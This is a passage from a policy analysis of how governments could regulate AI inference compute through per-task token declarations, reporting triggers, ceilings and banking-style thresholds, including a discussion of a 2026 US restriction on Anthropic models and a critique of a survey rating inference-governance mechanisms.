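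2 × 37 billion × 38.4 million = 2.8 × 10^18 FLOP

This is about a millionth of the training compute. The calculation leaves out attention, but including it would not close the gap. Matching the training compute would take roughly 47 trillion tokens, a little more than the hosting company Fireworks processes in a day for all its customers. A per-task rule therefore needs its own thresholds, separate from those for training.

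The declaration would be more useful if it covered a whole task. Caparelli Piochi also proposes that developers test for dangerous capabilities at the largest inference budget available to customers. The tester would know from a per-task figure how long to let an agent run. With only a per-call figure, the tester would let the model reason at length in a single call and miss what an agent can do in 300 steps.

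Most providers couldn't state a maximum for a whole task today, because they don't have one. A customer's software can keep sending requests for as long as the customer pays. An honest provider would have to declare "unlimited", and a regulator could respond by asking for the largest task the provider had served that quarter. The test budget could then follow real use. For open-weight models, Caparelli Piochi would replace the declaration with a statement in the model's documentation, which would inform testers but wouldn't bind anyone who downloaded the model.

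### Duties above a threshold and the example of banks

A trigger requires the provider to act once a task passes a set amount. The law could have several steps, like the tiers for training runs that Ruiloba Portilla describes. For example, the provider might have to keep the record for longer at one million output tokens, verify the customer's identity at 10 million, and notify a regulator at 100 million.

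Providers already have many of the tools needed to enforce a per-task compute limit. Anthropic, for example, could compare a hosted session's running total with a legal threshold as easily as with a customer's budget. Providers would still have to build a way to total usage per task when customers run the loop themselves, and the government would need an office to receive the reports.

That office could have many reports to review. Suppose the trigger counted all tokens, and 1% of the 40 trillion tokens Fireworks processes each day went to tasks large enough to report, averaging 20 million tokens each. Fireworks alone would send 20,000 reports a day, or more than seven million a year. If one in 100,000 of those tasks was dangerous, officials would have to find one dangerous case among about 100,000 harmless ones every five days.

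Banks have worked under a similar system for decades. They identify their customers and report suspicious payments and those above certain amounts. Ansari considers this a closer model for inference than arms control, because inference consists of vast numbers of small transactions, while arms control deals with a few large facilities. He concludes from banking that intermediaries can check identities on a very large scale, that reporting thresholds need regular adjustment, and that the system copes with evasion only because more than 200 jurisdictions take part in it.

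Thresholds ought to work the way he describes, but they haven't always. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and they file about 20 million such reports a year. The Treasury can change that figure but left it alone for more than 50 years, while inflation pushed more ordinary transactions above it.

A regulator could have good reasons both to raise and to lower a token threshold over time, and no single figure would satisfy both. More harmless tasks would exceed the threshold as people give agents longer jobs, which argues for raising it. But improved models would also need fewer tokens to complete a dangerous task, so a threshold that stayed the same would miss some of those tasks. Ansari estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by about a factor of three a year. If inference improved at the same rate, a threshold of 10 million tokens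 would have to drop to about 1.1 million after two years to catch the same tasks.

Banks also have long experience of customers who split payments to stay below the threshold. American law deals with this in three ways:

- A bank has to add together the cash transactions that it knows one person made on the same day.
- Splitting transactions to avoid a report is a crime, even if the money is legal.
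- Banks have to report suspicious patterns that stay below $10,000.

An AI law could copy all three, but the crime of splitting would be harder to prove. People rarely have a practical reason to deposit $9,000 twice instead of $18,000 once, but programmers divide large tasks all the time. They give parts to separate agents, start new conversations when the old ones grow too long, and use one company's model to check the output of another's. A prosecutor who found three tasks of 900,000 tokens would struggle to show that the customer had split the work to evade the law.

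The rule has caught innocent people even in banking. American tax officials seized money from small businesses that had earned it lawfully and happened to deposit it in amounts below $10,000, until Congress restricted the practice in 2019.

It is also unclear how much crime bank reporting prevents. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized well under 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. Reports help investigators in other ways, for instance by showing who paid whom once a crime has been discovered. AI records would probably be most useful in the same way. An investigator who traced an attack to one account could see how much computation the attack had used and which other tasks the account had run.

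The international part would take longest. According to Ansari, the financial rules developed over 30 years, with a standard-setting body, mutual inspections and a network of national intelligence units. He expects that an inference regime without anything comparable would face the same evasion and have no way to counter it.

### Refusing to go past a ceiling

A ceiling would require the most of providers. They can already stop a single request or pause a hosted session, but they would also have to prevent customers from raising the limit and enforce it in loops that run on customers' machines.

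The government would also need a way to decide on exceptions quickly. An agent might reach the ceiling overnight, halfway through converting a company's database, and the customer couldn't wait three weeks for a permit. The provider could grant a short extension without a permit and report it afterwards, but then reaching the ceiling would only trigger a report, instead of stopping the task, for any customer whose explanation the provider accepted.

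A narrower ceiling would be easier to defend. Providers already run classifiers that look for dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity, and the law could apply the ceiling only to tasks that are both large and flagged. Most long tasks in other subjects would not be affected. Such a rule would rely mainly on the classifier. The token limit would help mainly when a single request looks acceptable but thousands of similar ones don't, as when a customer probes one hospital's network for days.

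### How the US government acted through providers in June 2026

The American government has already used providers to cut people off from AI models, but those restrictions applied to particular models and users and did not limit reasoning effort or tokens.

On 12 June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 came out, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5, another new Anthropic model. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the ban shut out cyber defenders in partner countries and foreign employees of American companies. Anthropic suspended both models for all users a day later, probably because it couldn't quickly sort its customers by nationality.

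The department used export controls, which normally restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of the law unprecedented because it targeted people who merely used a model. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Anthropic's statement that the government believed somebody had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that a narrow weakness did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

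The government then relaxed the ban in stages. On 26 June it let selected organisations use Mythos 5. The letter quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos but Major Questions Remain* dropped the licence requirement for a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. By the end of the month the government had lifted the restrictions on both models. OpenAI faced no formal ban, but under government pressure it agreed to release GPT-5.6 first to a limited number of organisations that officials had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

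All this followed an executive order that had seemed to rule it out. The order states that it doesn't authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of AI models (quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*). Critics still saw the export controls as licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* also describes as licensing the "voluntary framework" that the administration reportedly completed in August but did not publish. Outsiders still don't know, among other things, which models the framework covers, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

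The episode suggests that providers can act quickly on an order, since one withdrew two of the world's most capable models within about a day. It gives less reason to expect precision, because the order divided users only by nationality and yet the result was that nobody could use the models. Under a per-task limit, providers would have to make much finer distinctions.

An effort limit also wouldn't have solved the problem the government described. If someone can bypass a model's safeguards, the model may answer a dangerous question at low effort, in a few thousand tokens. Restricting computation makes more sense when the danger comes from long tasks, such as searching a large program for flaws.

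Inference could still enter American policy through a government benchmark that measures when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. The NYU article points out that the June order lays the basis for one. A model's score will depend on how many tokens the testers allow. If they stop at one million and customers can use 50 million, a model could pass the test and still be dangerous in use, which is the second of Caparelli Piochi's gaps.

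### How well the existing tools would hold up

Ansari's survey is the most complete attempt so far to rate the tools a government could use to regulate inference. It covers 20 mechanisms: six monitor use, seven verify claims about it, and seven restrict it. Besides token counts and rate limits, they include output filters, rules on where a model runs, and off-switches. Ansari found a commercial basis for 15 of the 20. Two more need two or three years of integration, two need five to ten years of research, and the last, energy metering for each request, is speculative.

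He then rates each mechanism against four possible adversaries (developers, operators who run a model, users, and people who fine-tune one), each with low, medium or high resources. The table gives his ratings for the three mechanisms closest to a per-task limit, ordered from low to high resources. He considers none of the three applicable to developers.

| Mechanism | Against users | Against operators | Against fine-tuners |
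|---|---|---|---|
| Token accounting | Adequate, adequate, adequate | Inadequate, partial, inadequate | Not applicable |
| Reasoning-token accounting | Adequate, adequate, adequate | Partial, partial, inadequate | Not applicable, partial, partial |
| Rate limiting | Adequate, partial, partial | Adequate, partial, partial | Not applicable |

The table's top-left rating is favourable because even a state's intelligence service, as a customer, can't change the token count on a provider's server. Ansari rates account identity as inadequate against the same user, so the provider would know exactly how many tokens each account had used but not that one organisation was behind 50 of the accounts. A per-task limit depends on both the count and account identity, so the weaker rating applies to the limit as a whole.

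Against an operator with a state's resources, 17 of the 20 mechanisms are inadequate and three are partially adequate: secure hardware that can prove which program it runs, cryptographic signatures on a model's tool calls, and rate limiting.

Rate limiting doesn't seem to belong in that list. Ansari reasons that an operator who runs its own models must still cross a commercial platform's boundary "to reach commercial scale", where a quota would apply. But a state with its own data centres doesn't need to do that, and neither does anyone with only a few tasks to run. Ansari rates other mechanisms inadequate because an operator running its own models works outside the platforms "whose telemetry, filters, and quotas" they depend on. A rate limit is a quota, so by that reasoning it should be rated inadequate too. That would leave only two partial ratings, both for cryptographic or hardware methods.

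Ansari also rates token accounting oddly, as inadequate against an operator with few resources but partial against one with more. He doesn't explain why, though an operator with more resources should be better at falsifying a count.

He separately rates each mechanism's usefulness in four settings. He rates token accounting and rate limiting as main tools under domestic law and under the rules that cloud platforms impose on their customers. They are only supporting tools in international agreements, because providers run quotas under national law, and in industry self-regulation, because a voluntary promise binds only the companies that make it.

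Ansari rates reasoning-token accounting as a supporting tool in all four settings. He sees it as a source of information and warns that a regime which made it "carry primary regulatory weight would be misusing" it. A ceiling on reasoning tokens would give it that weight. But his definition of ordinary token accounting, which he rates as a main lever in two settings, also includes reasoning tokens, so the two tools are less distinct than his ratings suggest.

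The ratings are one person's judgement. A second rater checked the readiness grades of seven of the 20 mechanisms, agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two. Ansari reports a weighted kappa of 0.74, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Counting every disagreement equally lowers it to 0.53, and a single changed rating would move the weighted figure by about 0.13. Nobody else rated the adversaries or the settings, so the check doesn't cover the table above.

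Ansari's commercial evidence dates from May 2026, and he searched it by keyword instead of reading it all. His appendix lists Anthropic's task budgets as "per-task token ceilings", while noting that the public documentation leaves the details unclear. Anthropic calls the budgets a soft hint, and the model can exceed them, so a reader who relied on the appendix would wrongly think Anthropic already offered a per-task ceiling.

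His main findings still hold despite these problems. Providers sell most of the basic tools, and the tools do little against an operator who won't cooperate. But the ratings are better evidence of which tools exist than of how well they would work.

### What each duty would reveal about customers

The four duties differ in how much they reveal about customers, and ranking them this way gives a different order from ranking them by difficulty. Declaring a maximum budget reveals nothing about any customer. Keeping records reveals how much somebody used a model and when, which is sensitive but similar to what phone companies have long kept. A trigger connects a large task to a verified identity. A ceiling may need the most intrusive measures, because the provider could stop customers from restarting a task under a new name only by comparing what they write.

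Secure hardware could reduce the conflict with privacy by letting a program count tokens without showing anyone the text. Ansari thinks this could work in principle, but no legal framework yet exists for requiring it. He expects the politics to be easier than for training in some respects, because regulators can borrow from existing rules in finance and telecommunications, and harder in others. People who support inspecting a few companies' training runs may object to inspecting what millions of users ask.

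Governments also should not treat a report that a customer used 12 million tokens as evidence of wrongdoing. If they did, careful companies would keep their tasks small or leave for providers that didn't report, and the remaining reports would be less informative. Aviation, another of Ansari's models, already separates reporting an incident from liability for it, and an independent body investigates.

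Another concern is who would hold this power. Drawing on work by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, Ansari observes that many countries have little influence over how companies train models and can govern mainly how people use them. Rules on inference may be the only ones available to those countries, and some of their governments would also welcome a list of the heaviest AI users.

### Long proofs and other heavy use

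Most people who run very large tasks are probably doing something useful. A mathematician, for example, might want a million-line proof that a computer can check. At roughly ten tokens a line, the finished proof takes 10 million tokens. If the model writes ten tokens for every one it keeps, the project needs 100 million, which would cost $4,000 on GPT-6.2 Astra.

A ceiling of 10 million tokens would stop the model with about a tenth of the work done. A tenth of a proof may be worth nothing, because the rest could turn out to be impossible to prove. If 10 million tokens were instead the trigger for an identity check, the mathematician would show identification once and carry on.

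The project might stay under the ceiling if the model proved 500 intermediate results in separate tasks of 200,000 tokens each. Dividing a proof this way is good mathematical practice, but it would also be a way around the law. A legislature that allowed it for the mathematician would have to allow it for an attacker who divided a job the same way. If the legislature counted the pieces together instead, the project would exceed the ceiling and the proof would stop.

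Exemptions could reduce the damage. American banks can exempt some customers, such as government agencies and listed companies, from reports on large cash transactions, and a regulator could similarly exempt laboratories, hospitals or software firms with a record of large harmless tasks. The government's list of trusted partners for Mythos 5 was a rough version of this, but such lists favour organisations that officials already know. A university could apply once for all its staff, while a regulator would have trouble distinguishing an independent researcher with a good idea and $4,000 from the unknown customers the law is meant to stop.

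Security researchers would be even harder to exempt, because their work resembles an attack. A defender who searches a hospital's software for flaws uses the same prompts, the same tools and about as many tokens as a criminal would. The June ban cut off cyber defenders in partner countries for this kind of reason, and a low ceiling on flagged cybersecurity tasks would routinely cut defenders off too. Approving defenders individually, as OpenAI's Daybreak programme does, works better because approval depends on who is asking and why, and hardly at all on how many tokens they use.
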